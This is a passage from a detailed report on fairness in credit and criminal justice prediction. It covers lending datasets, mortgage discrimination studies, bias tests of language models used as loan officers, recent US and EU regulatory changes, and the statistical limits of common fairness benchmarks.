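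Two fairness methods tested on the same 300 people share much of this error, so the comparison between them can be more precise than either result alone. Researchers can also average the results over many random splits, which removes the luck of a particular split. But the file has only about 200 repaid loans in the group classed as female, so the margin of error can't fall much below 5 or 6 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,500 such loans, more than there are records in the file.

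Age is a safer choice of protected attribute than sex because the file gives it in years, which the coding errors don't affect. Foreign-worker status is a much worse choice because, once the codes are corrected, foreign workers make up fewer than 5% of borrowers, or fewer than 15 people in a test set of 300.

The Taiwan credit card data are large enough to avoid most of this. They cover 30,000 clients in 2005 and record sex as a separate variable. With 3,000 women who paid on time in a test set, the margin of error on their approval rate would be about 1.4 points instead of 10. But the clients already had credit cards, so these data also leave out refused applicants.

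## What do real lending records show that the small credit datasets cannot?

Larger sources fill some of the gaps in German Credit, the Taiwan card data and the TransUnion score curves. US mortgage lenders must report their decisions on individual applications, including rejections, and credit bureaus keep tracking people after a lender rejects them. Economists have used these records to study whether similar applicants get similar decisions and interest rates, and whether credit scores are equally accurate for everyone.

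### What mortgage disclosure records contain

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires lenders to ask applicants about their race and ethnicity. Since 2018 the records have also included the usual underwriting facts, such as credit score, debt-to-income ratio and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) found 2,067,993 applications for conventional 30-year home-purchase mortgages in the 2018 records. Lenders denied 6.5% of them, or about 134,000.

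HMDA data doesn't record whether borrowers repaid, so it can't show whether a lender's refusals were justified. The public version also leaves out credit scores, so it is much less useful to outside researchers than the confidential version.

*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) used the records for 2018 and 2019 to compare denial rates. Controlling for applicants' recorded circumstances cut the racial and ethnic gaps roughly in half. Lenders may know things about applicants that the records omit, so the remaining gaps aren't necessarily due to discrimination. But the study calculated that, for several groups, even a missing factor as closely related to approval and to race or ethnicity as the credit score would not fully explain the remaining gap. A single missing factor is therefore an unlikely explanation for those groups, though several weaker ones together could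 account for the gap.

The half that disappears can still reflect disadvantage. The study describes credit scores, income and down payments as a particularly large obstacle for minority applicants, so controlling for them removes part of that disadvantage from the comparison. Whether these controls are appropriate depends on how well they predict repayment in each group, which can't be determined from HMDA data.

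### Finding out about rejected applicants

The selective labels problem is worse in lending than in Broward County because a rejected applicant never has a loan to repay, whereas most Broward defendants eventually had two years of freedom. Suppose a bank approves people with short credit histories only if they also have unusually secure jobs. These borrowers will repay well, and an analyst who sees only their records will conclude that short histories are harmless. Lenders call attempts to estimate the missing outcomes "reject inference".

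In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used TransUnion records on 50 million people from 2009 to 2017, which they linked to property deeds, data on lenders and a marketing database. They had two ways to learn about rejected applicants.

The first was to look at their other debts. More than 90% of mortgage applicants had some other loan or credit card, and about half had a car loan. If an applicant fell at least 90 days behind on one of these within two years, the researchers counted it as a default. This measure was closely related to mortgage default among people who did get mortgages. It is probably least reliable for people with very little credit, because they have fewer other debts. Another limitation is that rejected applicants did not have a mortgage to pay alongside their other debts.

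The second method used the Community Reinvestment Act, under which regulators periodically examine whether banks serve poorer neighbourhoods. Banks lend more in those neighbourhoods shortly before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans because an examination is coming and has three extra defaults, the default rate among borrowers it would otherwise have refused is 30%. Blattner and Nelson estimated the actual rate at 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others.

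If a bank held minority applicants to a higher standard, the riskiest minority borrowers it approved would default less often than the riskiest other borrowers it approved. The two default rates do not show this pattern. However, they come from refinanced mortgages, mostly in poorer areas, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the market.

### Why credit scores are less accurate for some groups

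Blattner and Nelson compared how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default across groups of applicants. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for everyone else.

The gap in accuracy may arise because developers fit the model mainly to white and better-off borrowers and can't use race as an input. To test this, the researchers built their own models from the records of 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 facts about each. They fitted a separate model for each group, and also tried giving the groups equal weight in a single model. Neither change narrowed the gap much. This is some evidence against Hellman's suggestion that using race could make algorithms more accurate, at least for credit scores.

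Differences in the credit files explain much more. The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. The score also worked less well for people who had defaulted before or never had a mortgage. Together, such differences accounted for about half of the accuracy gap. The rest was mostly among people with no past defaults, possibly because their incomes were less stable. Adding records of payday loans (small, expensive loans that ordinary credit bureaus often miss) didn't help, so the kind of extra data matters.

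A lender can't fix this by changing its threshold. Suppose two groups each have 50 safe and 50 risky applicants, and the lender uses credit files to tell them apart. It classifies 90% of people correctly in the first group, where files are thick, and 70% in the second, where files are thin.

| | Thick files | Thin files | Thin files, after lending to more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe applicants approved | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
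| Risky applicants approved | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 38 of 50 |

To approve 45 safe people in the second group, the lender has to approve about two thirds of the people it had marked as risky. This satisfies equal opportunity, but the lender now makes 38 risky loans in the second group, compared with 5 in the first. Many of those 38 borrowers could end up worse off. With better files, the lender could approve the same 45 safe people and only 5 risky ones.

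Noise can also make a credit score look biased even when the errors favour no group. If one group's credit files contain little data, more of its high scores are too high by chance, and people with those scores will default more often than predicted. Blattner and Nelson's simulations show that noise alone can cause this miscalibration when the groups' underlying risks differ. This is one possible explanation for the Federal Reserve's finding that Black borrowers defaulted more often than other people with the same score.

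To estimate how much the noise matters, Blattner and Nelson modeled a mortgage lender that combines the credit score with its other information. In the model, making the score as precise for minority applicants as for others raised their approval rate by 8 percentage points and closed about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from approving people whom a fully informed lender would have approved. For low-income applicants, the approval rate rose by only 0.8 points, partly because better information also showed that some applicants were bad risks.

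The 8-point figure comes from a simulation and depends on how the researchers identified rejections. They counted an application as rejected if no new mortgage followed within nine months, which would include people who changed their minds. By this measure, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and just over half of the others. HMDA's 6.5% denial rate is for a different type of loan in a different period, but it is so much lower that many of the inferred rejections were probably not rejections. The difference in accuracy between groups is firmer evidence, since it doesn't depend on who was approved.

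### Who gains when machine learning predicts default?

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared traditional and machine learning predictions of default on US mortgages. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the machine learning models. A more flexible model can find patterns that a simple formula misses, and it can also infer a borrower's race from other facts. Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the effect to the additional patterns rather than to inferred race.

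An invented example shows how better predictions can widen a gap between groups. An old model gives everyone in two groups of 100 people a 6% risk of default. A new one correctly separates people with a 2% risk from people with a 10% risk. Seventy people in group A are in the safer category, but only 30 in group B. The average predicted risk falls to 4.4% in group A and rises to 7.6% in group B. If the lender charges riskier borrowers more, group B now pays more on average than it did under the old model, although 30 of its members pay less.

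The result is different if the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 5%. It would refuse all 200 people under the old model, but would approve 70 from group A and 30 from group B under the new one. Both groups gain, even though the gap between their approval rates grows from zero to 40 percentage points.

The researchers' own summary, VoxEU's *Effect machine learning credit markets*, reports that machine learning made interest rates more unequal among people who got mortgages but helped disadvantaged groups get approved. However, Blattner and Nelson cite a 2020 version of the study as a warning that machine learning can reduce approvals for these groups. The finding on interest rates therefore seems more dependable than the one on approvals.

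### Paying more for the same risk

Neither German Credit nor the Taiwan data records interest rates, so they can't show whether a lender charges some groups more. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, using US mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, or insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

These guarantees make unjustified price differences easier to recognise. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac take on most of the default risk and charge for it mainly according to the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers match on both, default risk gives a lender little reason to charge them different rates.

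Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more than others with equivalent risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. According to the summary of their 2019 working paper, the average difference was 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) on a first mortgage to buy a home, or about $160 in the first year of a $200,000 loan. They estimated the total cost to these borrowers at more than $450 million a year.

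Online lenders, which rely more on algorithms, had about the same racial differences in interest rates as other lenders on loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed. The differences were smaller for online lenders on FHA loans made from 2009 to 2015, and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. In the working paper, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) also estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 0.74 million and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but they found no discrimination in online lenders' approvals.

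So automating the decision appears to have helped more with approvals than with prices. An algorithm might, for example, charge some groups more because it raises prices for people who are unlikely to compare offers. The estimate of wrongful rejections is less certain than the price differences, because it is harder to know everything that could justify a refusal. The estimate also contrasts with the similar default rates Blattner and Nelson found among the riskiest approved borrowers, though the two studies cover different loans and use different tests.

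### Language models as loan officers

Lenders have started to use language models to help process mortgage applications, which makes a cleaner experiment possible. Researchers can give a model the same application twice and change only the applicant's race, so no unrecorded fact about the applicant can explain a difference in the answers.

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, a working paper by Donald Bowen, McKay Price and two colleagues. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) cites the August 2025 version. Bowen and colleagues took data from real loan applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. The language models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions greatly reduced the differences.

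*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) used simulated applications that stated the applicant's race. Some prompts gave only a credit score, while others added income, debts and loan size. The researchers turned off random variation in the models' answers so they could attribute any difference within a pair of applications to the race label. The size and frequency of the differences depended on the model and the prompt, so a lender can't assume one test covers every way it uses a model.

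Naming the applicant's race in the prompt is unrealistic, because a lender would normally keep that information from the underwriter. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) instead signaled race through names, using 15 associated with Black Americans and 15 with white Americans in 1,500 pairs of applications with matching finances. It found that the models' decisions were fair, but their internal processing still contained racial bias. Such a model would pass a test of its decisions, but a change to the prompt or further training might cause the bias to affect its decisions.

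*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found that names affected models. On realistic mortgage files, the models made systematic errors in judging whether applicants with non-English names were foreign. The best commercial model scored 80.8% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A method for calibrating the models' confidence raised the best score to 83.6% and reduced the bias.

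The newer experiments suggest that explicit discrimination by race may be fairly easy to remove from a language model's decisions. But these experiments can't detect the problem Blattner and Nelson found. Even a model that treats identical files the same way will make more mistakes about people whose files contain less information.

### What the law lets a lender measure

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans the use of race in credit decisions. Outside mortgages, lenders usually don't record race either, so anyone comparing racial groups has to estimate each person's race, usually from their surname and address.

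Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a particular neighbourhood. For someone with that surname who lives there, the odds of being Black are 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 2 to 1. The method would classify everyone in this position as Black and be wrong about a third of them.

Such mistakes, like the mixed-up sex codes in German Credit, usually make the measured gap smaller than the real one. Blattner and Nelson used a similar method to identify minority applicants. Their labels agreed well with the race and ethnicity that borrowers reported under HMDA, but the remaining errors may have made the gaps they measured too small.

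US lenders now have less legal reason to look for these gaps. For decades Regulation B, which implements ECOA, allowed claims of disparate impact. Under this test, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if it used a neutral-looking rule that hurt one group disproportionately and couldn't justify the rule. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that removed the test, effective July 21. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), this was the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulator had said ECOA doesn't cover disparate impact. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

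The new rule was still in force in early December 2026, but two lawsuits are challenging it. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C. in May. They argue in their complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and courts. According to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, the last written arguments are due on January 12, 2027, and the case will probably reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed the second suit in October, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

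Mortgage applicants have some protection that other borrowers lack. The Supreme Court has interpreted the Fair Housing Act to allow disparate impact claims (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A*, 2026). A rule that disproportionately excludes Black applicants could therefore still be illegal for a home loan, but federal regulators would no longer treat it as a violation of ECOA for a car loan or credit card.

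The revised regulation also bars for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who is eligible for special credit programs, which they could previously do to lend more to a disadvantaged group. This makes the group-specific thresholds in the TransUnion case study even harder to adopt.

The European Union is moving in the other direction, though slowly. Its AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope explains in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Developers of these systems will have to examine training data for bias, document how the systems work and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). *Digital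 Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new start date for credit scoring and similar uses as December 2, 2027.

The amendments also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes. This could make it easier for European lenders that have data on people's actual ethnicity to test their models with it, instead of guessing ethnicity from names and addresses.

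## How did these datasets become standard benchmarks, and should they remain so?

Economists who study lending can work with millions of mortgage and credit bureau records, but researchers mostly test new fairness methods on smaller, older datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* covers 558 papers from 2014 to mid-2021, which together used more than 200 datasets. Over 100 of these datasets appeared in only one paper. Adult, a census dataset, appeared in 118 papers, the Broward data in 81 and German Credit in 35.

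The Adult dataset comes from a US population survey of March 1994. Each of its 48,842 rows describes one person, including their education, occupation, age, sex and race, and the task is to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. It was created to test machine learning programs, and it is hard to think of a real decision that depends on this prediction.

The same datasets appear in more recent counts. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) checked which datasets were used in fairness papers from two leading conferences in 2023. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 studies from software engineering and updated its search in September 2025.

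| | 558 papers, 2014–2021 | Two conferences, 2023 | 95 software studies, to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 118 | 13 | 48 |
| Broward data | 81 | 8 | 30 |
| German Credit | 35 | 4 | 37 |

German Credit ranks higher among software engineers than among machine learning researchers. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) also found it to be the second most used dataset, with 15 methods tested on it, compared with 32 on Adult and 9 on the Broward data. The 2023 conference figures are too small to show whether any of the three is being used less.

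### Why the same files keep coming back

Fairness researchers need records about people that include an outcome to predict and a protected attribute to compare. Such data are scarce, partly because privacy law restricts who may collect them, and these three files are free. Reoffending rates in the Broward data also differ between groups, so an ordinary model trained on them produces a disparity that a new method can try to reduce. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), a logistic regression that didn't use the COMPAS score was correct for 67% of defendants, but the shares of Black and white defendants predicted to reoffend differed by 26 percentage points.

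Bao and colleagues describe how a popular dataset becomes almost compulsory. Researchers test a method on it in an influential paper, and others repeat the experiment in later papers so that readers can compare results. Reviewers come to expect the dataset, and authors who leave it out risk rejection. Conference deadlines make this worse, because authors sometimes run experiments on a new dataset while replying to reviewers, for which they may have less than a week. Getting access to other criminal justice data can take months, so a team in a hurry will download whatever is free and includes demographic labels.

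Software has made the choice even easier. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), AI Fairness 360, IBM's free toolkit for measuring and reducing disparities, comes with five datasets: Adult, the Broward data, German Credit, a Portuguese bank's marketing records and a US survey of medical spending. Researchers who load data this way may never check where the records came from. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) used the toolkit for five datasets, including the Broward data, and said the datasets needed no further cleaning.

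Barenstein showed in 2019 that the Broward data needed correcting, but *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (October 2026) still listed 7,214 people, the size of the file before the correction. Similarly, the German Credit file can't reliably supply sex or gender, but Simson and colleagues found that 10 of 22 papers using it reported extracting one or the other. In April and May 2026, Gupta and colleagues, *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* and *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* were still comparing men and women in German Credit.

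### The case against a recidivism benchmark

Bao and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using criminal justice data as a generic example for new fairness algorithms. Much of their argument would apply even if the data had no errors.

One problem is that a paper about a method has to beat other methods on some measure, and the data are used only to show that it does. Reviewers check the method much more carefully than the paper's assumptions about courts. While reviewing for leading machine learning conferences, one of Bao's co-authors several times found papers that treated a prediction of high risk as the better outcome for the defendant, because the dataset codes re-arrest as the "positive" label.

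A paper that treats a higher-risk score as the favourable outcome would find, on ProPublica's counts, that 72% of re-arrested Black defendants received one, compared with 52% of re-arrested white defendants. Flagging more white defendants could close this gap, and the paper could then report that it had achieved equal opportunity. The 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged and who had no new arrest would still be flagged. Other papers treat being granted bail as the favourable decision, although many defendants can't afford bail and stay in jail.

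Bao and colleagues also object to claims that a fairer algorithm would make courts fairer. Local officials decide what each score leads to, and judges decide whether to follow it. In one study they cite, the predicted chance of re-arrest for people labelled "high risk" ranged from 10% to 42% across tools. The guidelines for the Public Safety Assessment say courts should never use it to recommend detention, but Cook County, Illinois, recommended detention for people with the highest scores. There is also some evidence that judges depart from a tool's recommendations more often for Black defendants. A method that halves a disparity on a test set might therefore make little difference to who goes to jail.

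The choice of what to predict also involves a value judgement. If the goal is to minimise re-arrests, detention looks attractive, because people in jail have little opportunity to reoffend and the harm that jail does to them and their families isn't counted. Researchers who reuse the benchmark adopt this judgement, often without discussing it.

Some of these objections rule out more uses of the data than others. Coding mistakes are avoidable, and *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification* (2023) provides software that records "no new arrest" as the favourable label for the Broward data. The objection about real courts is harder to answer, but it applies mainly to papers that draw conclusions about courts. Bao and colleagues encourage researchers who use criminal justice data to work with criminologists, who know how agencies collected the records and how courts use the scores.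 They don't want researchers to abandon such data altogether.

### What a shared benchmark is good for

Many papers test whether an algorithm works on real records, with all their correlations, and make no claims about courts. A shared dataset lets readers compare the result with earlier ones. The researchers also didn't create the data, so they couldn't design it to suit their method. *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries* (2025) defends its use of the Broward data partly by arguing that it makes the work easier to reproduce.

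Results from papers that use the Broward data are less comparable than they appear, because the papers process the data differently. Simson and colleagues examined 69 of these papers, and the 59 that explained how they handled race used eight different methods. Thirty-eight dropped some racial groups, 20 merged groups, and only one kept all six categories. Keeping only Black and white defendants removes 1,064 of the 7,214 people in ProPublica's file.

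Recent papers differ just as much. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* used 5,278 people and seven facts about each, while *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* used all 7,214 people and 15 facts about each. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) ranked people by a risk score and treated age rather than race as the protected attribute. Half of the 262 prediction experiments that Simson and colleagues checked didn't clearly state which facts the model used, so readers often can't tell what a paper did.

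The other advantage, that the authors didn't invent the data, holds up better. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* includes a test on 10,000 simulated people whose financial details are unrelated to the protected attribute, while a separate set of facts acts as a proxy for it. Because the researchers know which facts are proxies, they can check whether a method detects them. But real loan records don't divide so neatly, since a fact such as income can both predict repayment and differ between groups. A method that works in the simulation could still fail on German Credit, which would be useful to know. The old datasets are therefore reasonable as one check on whether a method works, but poor evidence about which method a court or bank should adopt.

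### How researchers use the data now

The past year's papers show little sign that researchers are giving up these datasets. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, let people decide how much weight to give each of eight fairness measures, and tested it on Adult, the Broward data, German Credit and the medical survey. *FairRF* (2026) used the same four and the Portuguese bank data. *FairSplit* (October 2026) used Adult and the Broward data alongside photographs of faces.

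Other studies use the records in experiments with people. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) uses German Credit because most people can discuss a loan decision without special knowledge. Whether the dataset represents real borrowers matters less here, because the study is about how participants reason.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans to decide whether to grant parole to people whose profiles they had adapted from the Broward data. They wanted to measure the participants' own bias, so they made the base rate of reoffending the same for every combination of race and sex. They sampled equal numbers for each combination of race, sex and outcome, then turned each criminal record into four profiles (a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman), all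 with the same outcome.

This is a sensible way to separate the participants' bias from patterns in the data. But three of every four profiles describe fictional people, with names and ages taken from other defendants. Age is one of the best predictors of re-arrest in the original data, and changing the ages removes much of that connection. Participants who reasonably took age into account would therefore have gained little from it.

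Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with a simulated AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed bias. The average gap between a participant's false positive rates for Black and white candidates was 40 percentage points when deciding alone, 20 with a recommendation, and 17 with both a recommendation and a chart. Daish and colleagues concluded that the charts made decisions fairer.

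However, gaps tend to be larger when people decide fewer cases, and each participant in the first condition saw only two Black and two white candidates who had not reoffended. Someone who tossed a coin for every case would have an average gap of about 38 points in that condition, 27 in the second and 20 in the third. These figures are so close to the results that chance could explain most of the apparent improvement, although the researchers ran a simulation before the study and found no significant effect from the different numbers of cases. The researchers plan to release the altered dataset, so others may soon use it too.

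### Turning tables into prompts

Researchers have also used the same tables to test language models since at least 2023, when *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* tried all three. They first have to turn each row into text. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* writes each fact as a short phrase, such as "age is 34", and then asks a yes-or-no question. Some prompts also include four or eight solved examples. *BiasTrace* (2026) lists a Broward defendant's age, race, sex, charges and juvenile record, and asks the model to choose between "high risk" and "low risk".

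A language model's results on these tests can depend on how researchers choose the test cases. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight traditional fairness methods with eight ways of prompting a language model, using Adult, the Broward data and a file of 30,000 credit card customers. The traditional methods were better on every fairness measure, by 48% to 60% on average, and their accuracy was 11% higher.

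Earlier studies reported more promising results for language models. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to artificially balanced test sets, which contained equal numbers from each group and equal numbers with each outcome. When they balanced their own test sets, the language model methods scored 36% to 138% better on fairness. Balancing makes the task easier because it removes the difference in base rates, which removes the conflict between equalized odds and demographic parity.

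Most of the prompting tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model far behind today's best. Stronger models in the study also failed to beat the traditional methods, but the latest ones could perform differently. The finding about balanced test sets is likely to last longer because it concerns the test rather than a particular model.

Some tests of language models don't need the recorded outcome. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, described 3,000 invented decisions to 11 models and then changed a detail that should not matter, such as replacing "James Smith" with "Jamal Washington". Changes like this altered 2.2% of decisions on average. Trivial changes in wording or punctuation altered about 5%, so the 2.2% isn't evidence of racial bias. Changing the prestige of a source altered 5.8%.

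The researchers also wrote 300 cases using real charges, prior records and ages from the Broward data. GPT-5.2 changed its answers more often on these than all 11 models together had on the invented cases. The researchers suggest that their invented cases may understate bias in practice, but acknowledge that testing only one model limits this conclusion. A better comparison would be GPT-5.2's results on invented criminal cases alone. Still, the approach avoids a major weakness of the Broward data. It compares two answers about the same person, so it doesn't depend on whether police later arrested that person or missed an offence.

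Tests that ask a model to predict the outcome depend on those labels. The Broward file, or some of the many papers about it, may also be in a language model's training data. If so, a good score could partly reflect memorization, and a cautious answer about race could reflect how well known the dispute is.

### What could replace them?

Bao and colleagues suggest that when a paper doesn't need criminal justice data, reviewers should encourage a well-designed simulation instead. A simulation can show exactly when a method fails, because the researcher controls the base rates and the errors in the labels. Reviewers could ask for results across a wide range of settings, to keep authors from choosing only favourable ones. So far, papers seem to use simulations alongside the old datasets more often than in place of them, as *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* does.

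For research that really is about criminal justice, Zilka, Butcher and Weller (2022), in *A Survey and Datasheet Repository of Publicly Available US Criminal Justice Datasets*, identified 30 datasets and wrote detailed guides to 15. Several address particular weaknesses of the Broward data:

- The Virginia Pre-Trial Data Project followed 22,986 adults charged in October 2017 until their cases ended or until the end of 2018. Its follow-up fits decisions about pretrial release better than ProPublica's two years, and it records whether each defendant was released.
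- The Pathways to Desistance Study interviewed 1,354 young people repeatedly over seven years about their offending, and also collected their arrest records. Researchers can use it to study how often offending leads to arrest, but all the participants had committed serious offences as teenagers.
- JUSTFAIR contains over 570,000 federal sentencing decisions and names the judge in each case, which the Broward files don't.

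None of these appears among the nine most common datasets in Nepomuceno and Petrillo's review, or among those used by at least two papers in the 2023 conference count. They take more work to use than the Broward data, since the documentation for a criminal justice dataset can run to hundreds of pages. They are also suited to different questions, so no single one could simply replace the Broward data in a table of results.

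Researchers have adopted newer census data more widely. Folktables, which Ding and colleagues built as a successor to Adult, was already in 10 of the 2023 conference papers, three fewer than Adult. Some papers use both, including *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025). Folktables probably caught on partly because it offers a task very similar to Adult's, so researchers can switch without changing much else.

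Researchers are adopting alternative lending datasets more slowly. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* used German Credit and Adult, but also real lending records with property values and debt-to-income ratios. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) tested language models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. Larger collections, such as the FairGround corpus in *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), make it easier to find alternatives. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* loaded some of its data through FairGround, replaced Adult with Folktables and added records from Lending Club, an online lender. It left out German Credit but kept the Broward data.

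## Does the choice of dataset change which fairness methods look good?

A fairness method that outperforms others on one dataset often does worse than them on another. Its rank can also change when researchers split the same dataset differently into training and test data. Comparisons published since 2018 consistently show both effects, but their findings differ more on how much unfairness the standard datasets contain.

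### Ten splits of the same data

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, ran four fairness methods and four ordinary classifiers on five datasets. These were Adult, German Credit, two versions of the Broward data (one for any new arrest and one for violence) and the exam results of 118 firefighters from a Supreme Court case about promotions. The researchers trained each method on a random two thirds of the records, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times.

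No method was both the fairest and the most accurate on every dataset. A single method's results also varied widely depending on how the data was split into training and test sets. This is unsurprising for the firefighter data, where a test set has about 39 people and one changed prediction moves accuracy by 2.6 points. But results also varied widely on Adult, which has about 30,000 records. One method there had perhaps the best balance between accuracy and equal outcomes for men and women, but its fairness changed so much between splits that Friedler and colleagues thought it might be a less desirable choice. A paper that reported only one split could have made the same method look clearly better than the others or disappointing.

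They also compared two ways of coding race, one that kept all the racial categories and one with only the privileged group and everyone else. One of the methods adjusts the inputs so that each has the same distribution in every group, after which any classifier can use them. With a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, this method was consistently more accurate when there were only two categories, and its fairness also depended on the coding. With most other classifiers, the coding made little difference to accuracy or fairness. The researchers suspected that larger groups allow the method to preserve more information. Two teams could therefore test the same method on the same file and report different accuracies because one merged some groups first. This is a realistic worry for the Broward data, since Simson, Fabris and Kern found eight ways of handling race in papers that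 use it.

### How much can 2,112 defendants show?

A recent paper shows how little some of these rankings mean. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, from October 2026, tested 18 classifiers on 2,112 Black and white defendants from the Broward data. Four of them were ordinary models that didn't use race:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap between the races in the share predicted to reoffend |
|---|---|---|
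| Logistic regression | 67.05% | 26.2 points |
| Small decision tree | 67.00% | 23.9 points |
| Gradient boosted trees | 66.48% | 22.2 points |
| Random forest | 66.34% | 22.9 points |

The table seems to suggest that logistic regression is the most accurate model and the least fair. But the margin of error for each accuracy is

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 2,112) ≈ 0.020,

or 2 percentage points, and only 0.7 points separate the first model from the last. That is a difference of 15 correct predictions, 1,416 against 1,401.

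The ranking is somewhat more certain than the 2-point margin implies, because all four models were tested on the same people. If the test set contains many unpredictable defendants, every model does worse. The difference between two models depends only on the defendants whom one gets right and the other gets wrong.

Suppose logistic regression and the random forest disagree about 211 people, a tenth of the test set, and logistic regression is right about 113 of them and the forest about 98. The margin of error for the difference in accuracy is then

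1.96 × √211 / 2,112 ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 points. If the researchers had tested the two models on separate groups of 2,112 people, it would have been 2.8 points. So the paired comparison is about twice as precise, but 0.7 points is still well within the margin. The difference would be statistically significant only if the two models disagreed about fewer than 60 people or so.

Gaps between the races are harder to measure than accuracy because each compares two smaller groups, in this case about 1,276 Black and 836 white defendants. If a model flags half of the first group and a quarter of the second, the margin of error for the gap is about 4 points. Pairing helps here too, but the evidence is still too weak to call the boosted trees fairer than logistic regression. It does show that all four models have a large gap.

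The paper's main experiment compares strategies for choosing between classifiers as new cases arrive. The researchers drew streams of 50,000 cases from the same 2,112 people and averaged the results over 10,000 runs. This makes the comparison between strategies very precise, but it adds no information about the classifiers, because the streams reuse the same defendants.

### Models that change their minds

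The margins above allow for luck in who ends up in the test set. The training set is also a sample, and a different sample would have produced a different model. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured this effect by training 101 models on random resamples of the same training data and checking how often the models agreed about each person in the test set.

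Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of the models make the same prediction about someone. If B₀ models predict no new arrest, B₁ predict a new arrest, and B is the total, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

It is 1 if all 101 models agree and about 0.70 if they split 83 to 18. If they split 51 to 50, it is just under 0.5 and the prediction is effectively a coin toss.

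With random forests trained on the Broward data, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so whether they were labelled future reoffenders depended on which records happened to be in the training data. This instability was about the same for both racial groups. On Adult, most people scored above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

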